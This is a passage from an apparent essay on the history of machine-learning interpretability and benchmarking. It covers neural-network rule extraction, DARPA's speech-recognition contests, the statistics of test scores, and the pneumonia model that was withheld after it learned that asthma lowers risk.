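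After training, the researchers drew the weights from each person to each of the six units and looked for patterns. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another recorded the person's generation, and a third the branch of the family. The network could use these features to work out answers, since the father of someone in the youngest generation, for example, must be one generation up. The researchers had held back four of the 104 possible facts, and the network got all four right. They believed it had done so because it had captured the structure of the problem. Four cases are very few, and a bottleneck of six units practically forces a network to find compact features. Still, the researchers treated what the network had learned as a result in its own right, separate from its score.

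NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described in 1987, was larger and harder to interpret. It learned to pronounce English text by taking in seven letters at a time and using 80 hidden units to choose the sound of the middle letter. After training on about a thousand words of transcribed speech, it got 78% of the sounds right in a further passage from the same speaker.

Few of NETtalk's hidden units had an identifiable function. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore recorded the average activity of all 80 units for each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as *c* pronounced as in "cat", and had a program group the pairings that produced similar activity. The program separated the vowels completely from the consonants. It grouped the vowel pairings mostly by letter and the consonant pairings more by sound. Further networks trained from different random starting weights ended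 up with completely different weights but largely the same groupings.

That result gives some support to the earlier point about the two-weight network, whose weights could swap places without changing the output. Individual weights in NETtalk meant little, but the overall pattern of its activity was stable enough to study. The groupings show which distinctions the network drew, but not how it used them to choose a sound.

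### Whether a network is a theory

In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland published a network that learned to pronounce single words and reproduced many findings about human readers. For example, people are slow to read rare words with irregular pronunciations, such as "pint", but not common ones such as "have", and the network had the same pattern of difficulty. Psychologists then had to decide what such a network explained.

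Michael McCloskey replied in *Networks and Theories* (1991) that connectionist networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, although they may help people develop theories. If a psychologist received a sealed box that read words aloud with all the hesitations of a human reader, the psychologist would have to explain the box as well as the human reader. Opening the box would not help much if it contained thousands of weights. Seidenberg and McClelland could describe their network's layout and how they had trained it, but they could not say in any detail what it had learned about English spelling, or which features of its design made it resemble people.

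McCloskey thought that psychologists could use networks the way medical researchers use animals. A researcher can damage or take apart a network in ways that would be impossible with a person, and use the results to build a theory. On this view, researchers still have to develop an explanation after the network starts to perform well.

Seidenberg answered in 1993 with a distinction borrowed from the linguist Noam Chomsky. A descriptive theory sets out the regularities in a body of data, while an explanatory theory derives them from more general principles. Goldsmith (1998) used the distinction against a later version of McCloskey's argument, pointing out that such critics are asking for a descriptive theory. For Seidenberg, the theory consisted of general principles about how networks learn and represent things, rather than the trained network itself. Running the network tested whether those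 principles led to human behaviour.

The two arguments are partly about different things. Seidenberg's principles could explain why a reader who learns in a certain way ends up slow on "pint", even if nobody can trace the steps by which the network reads it, whereas McCloskey wanted an account of those steps. Seidenberg's position also needs an independent reason to believe the principles, since quite different designs might produce the same pattern of errors. Many philosophers thought that connectionist models had such support because they resembled the brain, a belief that *Connectionism Reconsidered* calls into question. But both psychologists, unlike the engineers of the 1960s, accepted that matching human behaviour was not enough by itself.

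### Extracting rules from trained networks

People who wanted to use networks in medicine or engineering needed to explain a network's decisions to users who were accustomed to expert systems. Some researchers tried to meet Michie's strong criterion for these users by turning trained networks into rules. In 1995 Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle surveyed these techniques. They distinguished methods that analyze a network unit by unit from methods that treat it as a black box and learn rules from its outputs.

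The simplest unit-by-unit method is to find the combinations of inputs that are enough to switch a unit on. In the exclusive-or network above, the hidden unit has weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on. This gives the rule "hidden if A and B". At the output, A contributes 1, which is enough to pass the threshold of 0.5 unless the hidden unit is on and subtracts 2, so the rule is "output if A and not hidden", with a matching rule for B. Substituting the first rule into the other two gives "A and not B, or B and not A", which is exclusive-or.

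Listing the rules for when a unit switches on is difficult because its inputs can combine in so many ways. Two inputs have four possible combinations of on and off, but the 80 hidden units that feed each output of NETtalk have about 1.2 × 10²⁴. An efficient search avoids checking most of these combinations, but the number of rules can also be enormous. If a unit switches on whenever at least 40 of its 80 equally weighted inputs are active, a complete list of the minimal rules has about 10²³ entries, one for each set of 40 inputs.

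Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik dealt with that case in 1993. Their method gathers similar weights into groups, treats the weights within each group as equal, and writes a single rule of the form "if at least 40 of these 80 are true". They started from networks built from an expert's rules, so the units already had names and the weights tended to fall into groups. Ordinary networks lack these advantages. Their hidden units also take values between on and off, and rounding those values to get a tidy rule can change the answers. In 1996 Mostefa Golea proved that finding the smallest set of if-then rules equivalent to a trained network is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

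The black-box methods avoid searching through the weights. Mark Craven and Shavlik's program Trepan, for example, ran inputs through a trained network and built a decision tree that imitated its outputs. This works on a network of almost any size or design, and a user can check how often the tree's outputs match the network's. But the tree is a post-hoc explanation in Lipton's sense, and it can produce the same output as the network through a different process.

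## DARPA's speech contests and the spread of benchmarks

A benchmark is a public task with a fixed dataset and a score for ranking competing methods. Benchmarks became standard in American speech research in the late 1980s, largely because researchers needed funding from sponsors who no longer trusted them. Two decades earlier, a powerful critic had told those sponsors that nobody understood speech well enough to build a machine that recognised it.

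### Pierce's attacks on translation and speech research

John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, had supervised the team that developed the transistor. In 1966 a committee he chaired for the National Academy of Sciences persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. The committee recommended fundamental research in computational linguistics instead, and compared the field's challenges to those of particle physics.

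Pierce was blunter about speech recognition. In a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, he described most people who built speech recognisers as "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He called their work "an experience, not an experiment", and said that their elaborate systems did very little or failed in obscure ways and that nobody gained any definite knowledge from them.

Pierce thought that a machine able to type whatever anyone said would need a native speaker's knowledge of English, so engineers should wait for the science. Liberman (2010) writes in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of a speech researcher at IBM, that most of the people who ran American engineering after the war agreed that science should come first. After Pierce's letter, most US companies and universities either left speech recognition or retreated to easy versions, such as recognising single words from a small vocabulary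 spoken by one known person.

Pierce had also complained that researchers could not tell whether they were making progress, and engineers could fix that without a science of language. From 1972, Jelinek's group at IBM compared methods on fixed training and test recordings, using scores calculated by computer. Each attempt was then an experiment, at least in the sense that anyone could compare its result with the last one, though this did not address Pierce's complaint about ignorance.

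Shared test data predated DARPA's contests. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, trace it to two Bell Laboratories researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, who had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits around 1960. Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their method recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters. When Highleyman and Kamentsky tried the method on their own 1,800 characters, it recognised 19.6%. Highleyman then offered to post the data to anyone who paid for copying and shipping. Bledsoe trained the method on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten, which may be the first recorded use of a held-out test set.

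The gap between 78.4% and 19.6% shows that scores from different data can hardly be compared. According to Orr and Kang, researchers came to accept scores on Highleyman's data as measures of what a method could do. Researchers had therefore adopted a common benchmark long before a sponsor required one.

### Why DARPA wanted scores

In its early decades DARPA gave large grants to a few leading laboratories and left them mostly alone. According to a DARPA-commissioned history of the agency's computing programme in the 1980s, quoted by Koch and Peterson, managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work they funded, and researchers had an understanding not to embarrass each other in front of a manager. Managers therefore watched presentations for "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

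In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with only a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition. The team whose program correctly transcribed the most words from recordings it had never processed would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Charles Wayne, who had just moved to DARPA from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987. Liberman gives more credit to Jelinek's example and to Wayne, and dates Wayne's programme to 1986. According to Liberman, DARPA at first mainly wanted to convince sceptics that the new programme would avoid the "glamour" and "deceit" that Pierce had complained of.

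The arrangement became known as the common task framework. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Raji, Bender and colleagues, lists its three parts as public training data, competitors with the same task, and a referee who scores their entries.

Researchers complained at first, and one compared the regular tests to being back in first grade. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) places the tests in a familiar pattern in which outsiders tend to impose numerical standards on experts they distrust, as when political pressure drove the US Army Corps of Engineers to adopt cost-benefit analysis. But the speech researchers soon began to score themselves far more often than DARPA required, in some cases every hour. Liberman later called the cycle of training and testing "addictive".

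This history is fairly good evidence that funders' wish for measurable progress changed how researchers worked. However, Jelinek's group had already been scoring its work for over a decade when DARPA made scoring a condition of funding for researchers who had not chosen it.

### Rules against probabilities

The 1987 contest had two entries. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a rule-based system, and the company BBN entered a statistical one, a hidden Markov model.

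Rule-based speech recognition applies the approach of expert systems to sound. People study recordings and write down the signs of each speech sound. An *s*, for example, is a stretch of high-pitched hiss, and a *t* is a brief silence followed by a burst of noise. The program looks for these signs, labels the sounds, and uses more rules to assemble them into words. A person can trace why the program chose a word, but the rules need many exceptions because speakers alter each sound depending on the sounds around it.

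A hidden Markov model treats a word as a series of states, roughly one for each stretch of sound. The program receives the recording as a sequence of short slices and cannot observe which state produced which slice. Each state has a probability of producing each kind of slice and a probability of giving way to the next state. Training sets these probabilities from recordings. Paul's *Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models* describes a "flat start", in which every state begins with the same values, so any difference between an *s* and a vowel must come from the data.

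The words "say" and "ace" contain the same two sounds in opposite orders. Suppose a program divides a recording into slices and labels each one either hiss or voice. In the program's model, the *s* state produces hiss with probability 0.9 and voice with probability 0.1, and the vowel state produces hiss with probability 0.2 and voice with probability 0.8. After each slice, the model is equally likely to stay in the same state or move to the next one. The recording has three slices, labeled hiss, hiss and voice in that order.

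If the word was "say", the speaker may have spent two slices on the *s* and one on the vowel, or one on the *s* and two on the vowel:

- two slices of *s*: 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.162
- one slice of *s*: 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.036

The total is 0.198. The same calculation for "ace", with the vowel first, gives 0.001 + 0.0045 = 0.0055. The recording is 36 times as probable if the word was "say", so the program chooses "say". A full system also accounts for how likely each word is in its context and searches over whole sentences.

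BBN's model won narrowly in 1987. Five more teams joined the next year, and the hidden Markov model beat the rule-based system decisively. Koch and Peterson conclude that the contests settled a question that years of argument had not. That slightly overstates what the 1988 results showed, since one team may have had better engineers than another, but later results supported the conclusion. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s but had needed faster computers and more recordings to perform well.

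The winning model was much less opaque than a neural network, because people had designed its states and could follow its arithmetic. But its builders gave up the claim to describe speech correctly. The model assumes that each slice of sound depends only on the current state, which is not true of human speech. John Makhoul, who helped build the BBN system, recalled that linguists who cared about theory had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". DARPA accepted the models because they recognized more words correctly.

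Engineers turned out not to need a better science of speech, though it might have produced better rules. Liberman reports that small improvements over several decades made speech recognition and machine translation "quite workable" in many applications, without any major breakthrough. This is strong evidence against Pierce's advice that engineers wait for the science. Liberman, a linguist, also hoped that the resulting tools would let scientists study language in new detail, as the microscope and telescope had done for other subjects.

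### Counting wrong words

The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate. A computer lines up the program's output with what the speaker said, in whatever way gives the fewest errors, and counts the substituted, deleted and inserted words.

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words spoken

| Spoken | show | all | the | ships | in | the | gulf | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
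| Output | show | tall | | ships | in | the | gulf | now |
| Error | | substitution | deletion | | | | | insertion |

This output has three errors in seven spoken words, a word error rate of about 43%. The rate can exceed 100% if the program inserts enough extra words.

The word error rate counts every error the same. A program that transcribes "do not fire" as "do fire" has made one error in three words. It would get the same score for omitting "do", which hardly matters. The researchers knew that the measure was crude, and at a DARPA workshop in 1989 they argued heatedly over whether to score programs on identifying what the speaker wanted as well as on transcription. But anyone could compute the word error rate in the same way, and a measure of meaning would have been much harder to apply consistently.

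### From many values to one

DARPA extended the method to finding documents, extracting facts from text, summarising and translating. In 1993 a government programme brought it to face recognition, where few researchers had tested their systems on a common database. Around the same time, Bell Laboratories released MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that became one of the best-known datasets in machine learning. Academic researchers already had the UCI datasets. Companies later ran their own contests, and Netflix offered a million dollars in one for a better way to recommend films.

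Koch and Peterson argue that this spread changed what the field valued. They interviewed 45 people, including the DARPA officials who introduced the scoring, inventors of statistical methods at Bell Laboratories and BBN, early organisers of the main machine learning conference, and researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Apple. They also searched about 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues for keywords linked to five approaches, to estimate how often researchers published on each.

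Koch and Peterson distinguish two ways of judging research. In most basic science, peers weigh qualities such as accuracy, simplicity, explanatory power and theoretical interest over several years. Applied research often needs a quick and clear verdict, so a central body picks one or two qualities and measures them. Koch and Peterson argue that AI adopted the applied approach for the whole field, and that predictive accuracy replaced the other values. A top benchmark score eventually became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the major conferences.

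Their own evidence suggests that this took a long time. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, when benchmarks were already spreading, decision trees and other models that people could inspect were fashionable. Papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored programs that learned from little data. Theorists also valued qualities besides accuracy. Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning required a method to be efficient as well as accurate, and Vladimir Vapnik's tied accuracy on new cases to the simplicity of the model.

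Publications on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, after the 2012 ImageNet contest, while work on other approaches stayed roughly level and so became a smaller share of a fast-growing field. The publication data cannot show that benchmarks caused this shift, because the field had used benchmarks for 25 years without settling on one method. Koch and Peterson also point to cheap parallel computing, huge datasets and funding from large technology companies. Benchmarks probably made it easy for researchers to give up explanation once an opaque method scored far higher than the others, but for a long time benchmarks did not require them to do so.

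### What a test score guarantees

Benchmarks have a mathematical justification. Suppose a model has some true error rate, meaning the share of mistakes it would make on an unlimited supply of examples. Researchers can only observe its error rate on *n* test examples. If those examples are independent random draws from the same supply, Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading they can be. The probability that the observed rate differs from the true rate by more than *ε* is at most

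2e^(−2*nε*²)

Now suppose that researchers test *k* models, all fixed before anyone looks at the test data. The probability that at least one of the *k* scores is off by more than *ε* cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most 2*k*e^(−2*nε*²). Setting this equal to a small number *δ* and solving for *ε* gives

*ε* = √( ln(2*k*/*δ*) ÷ 2*n* )

With 1,000 models, 10,000 test examples and *δ* = 0.05, 2*k*/*δ* is 40,000, and its natural logarithm is about 10.6. Dividing that by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.023. With a probability of at least 95%, all 1,000 scores are within 2.3 percentage points of their true values.

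The number of models makes little difference to the margin of error, which rises from 1.4 points for a single model to 3.0 points for a million. The size of the test matters much more. If a thousand models are tested on only 100 examples, their scores could be off by 23 points.

The formula does not depend on how a model works. It applies equally to five readable rules and to a network with a billion weights, so researchers could check a model they did not understand as rigorously as one they did. For the same reason, a good score does not show how a model works. The guarantee also no longer holds when new examples come from a different source, as with Ratti's cancer network.

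According to Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2026), a score can be trusted only if the test data are independent of the models, drawn independently from a single source, and numerous enough. Word error rates already strain these conditions, because one mumbling speaker can cause a run of errors.

Researchers also break the rule about fixing models in advance when they look at their scores, adjust their models and test again. In an extreme case, a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers came from coin tosses, so no program can be right more than half the time on new questions. A team submits 1,000 sets of random guesses and reverses every set that scores below 50%, which leaves each set right slightly more than half the time on this test. If the team then answers each question by majority vote of the 1,000 sets, it will score about 60% on the test but still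 50% on new questions. The test score is off by ten points instead of 2.3 because the team used the test to build the model.

### Why benchmarks worked anyway

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet and reused them for years, which should have made benchmarks go badly wrong. Hardt accepts all the usual criticisms: benchmarks narrow research, encourage gaming, reproduce social biases, depend on badly paid labour and favour large companies.

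Hardt defends benchmarks by arguing that their rankings of models hold up across datasets. More than 15,000 papers reported results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, yet models that did better on it generally also did better on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

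The scores themselves did not carry over, even between similar datasets. The defence of benchmarks is therefore strong for comparing methods, which is how the field used them, but much weaker for deployment, where a hospital, for example, needs to know how many tumours a program will miss.

Raji and colleagues object to the claims people base on benchmark scores. They do not deny that broad benchmarks are useful, but they argue that no finite collection of tasks can represent a general ability. They compare these benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that promises to show everything in the whole wide world, but has arbitrary rooms, including one for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. DARPA's contests had set narrow, practical tasks, so the test could closely resemble the use. Later benchmarks, such as ImageNet for vision and GLUE for language, gathered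 whatever tasks were convenient, and researchers treated high scores as progress towards general understanding.

Social scientists ran into a related problem in the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how young people's lives would turn out. All the models did badly, and some researchers wondered whether life outcomes are simply unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the scores could support this conclusion only if researchers ruled out other explanations, such as too few families in the data or missing information about them. They recommend a procedure from psychological testing, in which researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, list what else must be true for it to follow, look for evidence on each point, and narrow the conclusion to fit that evidence. Many such conclusions depend on facts about the model or the world that researchers cannot learn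 from a score.

Benchmarks can also mislead researchers about which ideas deserve time. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) note in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that support vector machines, a method with attractive mathematical guarantees, did better than neural networks on the tests of the late 1990s, so researchers moved to them. Neural approaches to translation existed by 1997 but did not outperform other methods until the mid-2010s, when there was enough data and computing power. Both examples count against the view that benchmarks are to blame for opaque models, since in these cases the scores held neural networks back.

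### Benchmarks that fill up

A benchmark saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. On MNIST, the best methods now get about 99.87% of the digits right, so the leaders differ by a handful of images. ImageNet took nearly a decade to saturate, but many newer benchmarks saturate within months. Lotfi and colleagues describe the leading benchmarks as largely saturated by mid-2026, and cite a study of sixty language-model benchmarks that found that saturation was the norm. Researchers usually respond with a harder test. Campolo observes that this keeps the rankings moving in an orderly way and postpones the theoretical disputes that benchmarks had set aside.

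Even on harder questions, a weaker model may outscore a stronger one because its training included more material like the test. Hardt points out that language models train on huge collections of internet text, so nobody outside the company that built a model knows how much of a test, or of similar material, it has already processed. Researchers can partly correct for this by giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing.

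Rankings have also become less stable, because a benchmark for language models typically combines many tasks. For example, if a benchmark ranks two models by their average place on three tasks, and model A beats model B on two of them, A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weaker models might then be added that finish behind both A and B on the first two tasks but between them on the third, where B is first and A drops to fourth. A's average becomes 2 and B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads, although neither model has changed. Hardt's defence of the ImageNet era rested on stable rankings, so it is weaker for current systems.

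The people who mark a model's answers may know less than the model does. Companies can use other models as judges, but these tend to favour their own output. Hardt reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction reduces the human marking needed by no more than half.

Lotfi and colleagues want to keep benchmarks but use several kinds of evaluation side by side. They also propose longer grants and protected places to publish work that nobody can rank. They argue that a transcript can be checked against the speaker's words, but people still have to agree on standards for judging whether a system is safe or interpretable.

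## A pneumonia model withheld because nobody knew what it had learned

In the mid-1990s a research group based in Pittsburgh trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, then decided not to use it on patients. According to Rich Caruana, a member of the group, the network was their most accurate model. But a readable model trained on the same data had learned that asthma makes pneumonia less deadly, and nobody could check what the network had learned. By giving up accuracy for the sake of understanding, the group went against the norm of accepting opaque models.

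### Eight models of pneumonia deaths

Doctors treat mild pneumonia at home and severe pneumonia in hospital. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues wanted to identify more patients who could safely stay at home, which would be cheaper and usually more comfortable. Their 1997 paper, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients had died. Each record covered 46 variables, such as age, temperature, blood test results and whether the patient had asthma. The team built eight models from 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352. The neural network was tiny by later standards, with eight hidden units and about 600 weights.

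The researchers tested each model by selecting the patients it predicted to be at lowest risk and counting how many of them had died. When they selected about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died, whichever model they used. The error rates of the eight models were always within one percentage point of each other.

One of the eight models consisted of if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5. The group already knew from this work that a model could be accurate and still dangerous. The doctors in the group wanted about 99% of the patients labelled low risk to survive, but the most accurate rule set, at 89.9%, labelled almost everyone low risk, including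 422 of the 451 test patients who died. A rule set that met the doctors' standard labelled 1,521 patients low risk, of whom 15 died, but its accuracy was only 44.6%.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In a 2017 talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the rule-learning program one night produced an odd rule, which said that pneumonia was less likely to kill people who had asthma. At the next project meeting, the doctors said the pattern was probably real. Asthma patients notice breathing trouble early and see a doctor sooner. Doctors consider these patients high-risk, so they often admit them straight to intensive care, and the treatment works so well that they die less often than other pneumonia patients.

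Some invented numbers show the danger. Suppose pneumonia kills 20% of asthma patients who stay at home, 5% of those in intensive care, and 10% of all other patients under their usual treatment. If doctors send every asthma patient to intensive care, the records will show a death rate of 5% for asthma patients and 10% for everyone else. A model trained on these records will learn that asthma patients have half the risk of other patients, which is true of the records. But if a hospital uses the model to decide who can go home, asthma patients will be among the first sent home. Of every 1,000 sent home, 200 will die, compared with 50 if they had gone to intensive care.

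A held-out test set does not reveal this problem, because the asthma patients in it also received intensive care. The test even penalises the right answer. Suppose the researchers score each prediction by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a death as 1 and survival as 0. If a share *r* of the patients died and the model predicts a probability *p* for each of them, the average score is

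*r*(1 − *r*) + (*p* − *r*)²

Lower scores are better. With *r* = 0.05, a model that predicts 5% scores 0.0475, and one that predicts 20%, the true risk at home, scores 0.07.

A model can learn from the records how likely patients were to die under the treatment their doctors chose, but the hospital needs to know how likely they would be to die at home. Cooper and colleagues recognised this difference. To address it, they explicitly assumed that a hospital patient with a very low probability of death would also have a very low probability of death at home, but this is false for asthma patients.

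The group knew ways to remove the asthma pattern from the network, such as retraining it without asthma patients. But they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The group therefore chose logistic regression, which multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight for asthma and change it.

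### How much the group gave up

Caruana gave this account about twenty years later, while developing readable models at Microsoft. The 1995 and 1997 papers report neither the asthma rule nor a decision to withhold the network. The account is plausible, though, because the 1997 paper describes the network's black-box nature as a weakness, since it was hard to inspect what the network had learned or to add medical knowledge to it.

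There were also more ordinary reasons to set the network aside. Ambrosino and colleagues wanted a model simple enough for a doctor to work out on paper, which was hardly possible with the network's 600 weights. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997) derived a readable alternative from 14,199 patients, evidently the same ones. Their rule, published in *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, sorts patients into five classes. Later studies covering 6,773 patients in five countries found that it improved care.

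The loss of accuracy was probably small. Accuracy here is usually measured by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Caruana and colleagues mention a second dataset on which the network beat logistic regression by 0.86 to 0.77. That comparison comes from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), in which the models predicted severe complications as well as deaths. The same logistic regression method scored 0.829 with half as much training data, so its 0.77 may have been a fluke of how it selected variables. The rule-based model scored 0.851, which was not significantly different from the network's 0.863.

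The 2005 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, makes a good case for accuracy. It estimates that using the network could reduce hospital admissions from 59.2% of patients to 42.6% and save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States. Even a reduction of one percentage point would save $89 million, so a slightly more accurate model could be worth a lot. However, 132 of the 394 patients whom the network would have sent home had been in hospital. The researchers had to assume that these patients would have done equally well at home, an assumption that fails for asthma. They acknowledged this and said that the model would need an experimental study before anyone could be sure of its effects.

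### A readable model with competitive accuracy

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model, a method that statisticians invented in the 1980s. The model adds up a separate contribution from each variable and converts the total into a probability:

score = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(temperature) + …

probability of death = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

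Each *f* is a curve that a person can see on a graph. In logistic regression every *f* has to be a straight line, but here a training program uses many small decision trees to fit curves of any shape. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5 °C adds at least 1. If nothing else changes the score, an 86-year-old with such a fever has a score of at least −0.85 and a risk of at least about 30%.

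A sum of separate curves misses combinations. Cancer, for instance, raised the risk most in the youngest patients. The researchers therefore had the program search all 1,035 pairs of variables for combinations that improved the predictions, and it kept ten. A person can view each pair as a coloured map. They also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. These are the AUC scores:

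| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The comparison did not include a neural network. Caruana later said the new model was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s, which fits the paper's statement that the old network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02.

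The new model had also learned the asthma pattern, and its graphs showed others the group had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana later added heart disease. The researchers suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive treatment. They also found that the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, because normal values were coded as zero in the hospitals' data.

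Doctors can repair such a model by deleting or redrawing a curve, but they need to know what the right curve is. In the invented example, deleting the asthma curve would raise the predicted risk of asthma patients from 5% to about 10%, still half their true risk at home. Leaving asthma out of the data would not work well either, because related variables such as wheezing could carry part of the same pattern. Caruana recommends keeping such variables in the data and correcting the finished model. The right correction also depends on how the model will be used, since an insurer forecasting deaths under current treatment should keep the asthma curve unchanged.

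Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves show correlations and would change if variables were added or removed. Readers also notice patterns mainly when these contradict what they already believe. Doctors questioned the asthma rule because they knew that asthma was dangerous, but they might not have noticed a false pattern that sounded sensible. Each curve is easy to read, but the model that predicts hospital readmission has more than 4,000. The researchers suggest showing doctors only the curves that matter most for a given patient.

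### Whether readable models are less accurate

Many researchers believe they have to choose between accurate models and readable ones. Caruana charted this trade-off in slides for a 2017 talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, with neural networks at the accurate end, simple decision trees at the readable end, and question marks in the corner for models that are both. The additive model was an attempt at a model that is both accurate and readable.

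The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further and called the trade-off a myth, at least as a general rule. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) criticised a similar DARPA chart that had no data behind it. She argued that when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age or blood pressure, simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team far more, because it led them to errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

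Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 inputs, but a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences predicts arrests about as well. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will have at least one error. But COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin notes that people could probably understand it if it were public. The example is therefore good evidence against buying secret models, but weaker evidence about neural networks.

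Rudin also rejected the compromise of keeping the opaque model and adding a post-hoc explanation. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the original model unnecessary, so any useful explanation must be wrong in some cases. Explanations can also be uninformative. In Rudin's example, the parts of a dog picture highlighted as evidence for "Siberian husky" look almost the same as those highlighted for "transverse flute".

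Rudin proposed banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Rudin had never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a fully opaque model. But she conceded that readable models take more expertise and computing to build, and that a rule applied too broadly could discourage companies from useful work.

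The results for pneumonia and hospital readmission support Rudin, since the additive models matched or nearly matched the best opaque ones. Both problems used tables of meaningful variables, though, whereas a single pixel of an X-ray means nothing to a doctor. Rudin acknowledged that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision but argued that designers can build some readability into those models too. Hospitals adopted deep learning without waiting for such designs. In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, the head of breast imaging at Massachusetts General Hospital reported that a deep learning model processed all of the hospital's roughly 50,000 screening mammograms a year and passed the results to the radiologist.

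### The comparison with drugs

Caruana defended the lesson of the pneumonia study in a debate at a symposium on interpretability in December 2017. NeurIPS lists Yann LeCun and Patrice Simard as the other speakers. LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, argued that careful testing is what matters. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers discovered, around 1970, how it worked. Drug companies test new drugs in stages, starting with animals, and stop a trial if too many people die. Caruana answered with the asthma rule. The network had passed its test, and people found the flaw only because they could read another model. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, written for the same symposium, Lipton (2017) complained that neither supporters nor critics of interpretability defined the term.

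The philosopher Alex John London developed LeCun's side of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Designers of expert systems had wanted a system to justify its advice by the causes at work in a disease, much as Clancey had wanted MYCIN's rules to rest on models of disease. London replied that medicine often lacks such knowledge, and that opaque decisions are more common in it than critics realise. When people understand causes poorly, a confident explanation may be wrong, so verifying that a treatment works can matter more than explaining why. The point is strong because doctors have long used useless treatments that plausible theories supported.

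In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who had popularised backpropagation, put the question more sharply on Twitter. He asked people to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between a black-box AI surgeon that cured 90% of patients and a human surgeon who cured 80%. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

Most people would probably say no, since the AI surgeon cures ten more patients in a hundred. But Hinton's example assumes the cure rates are known. The Pittsburgh group had only a test score and did not know how many patients would live if hospitals followed the network's advice. The example also leaves out the option Rudin cares about, a readable system with a 90% cure rate.

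### What a trial can find

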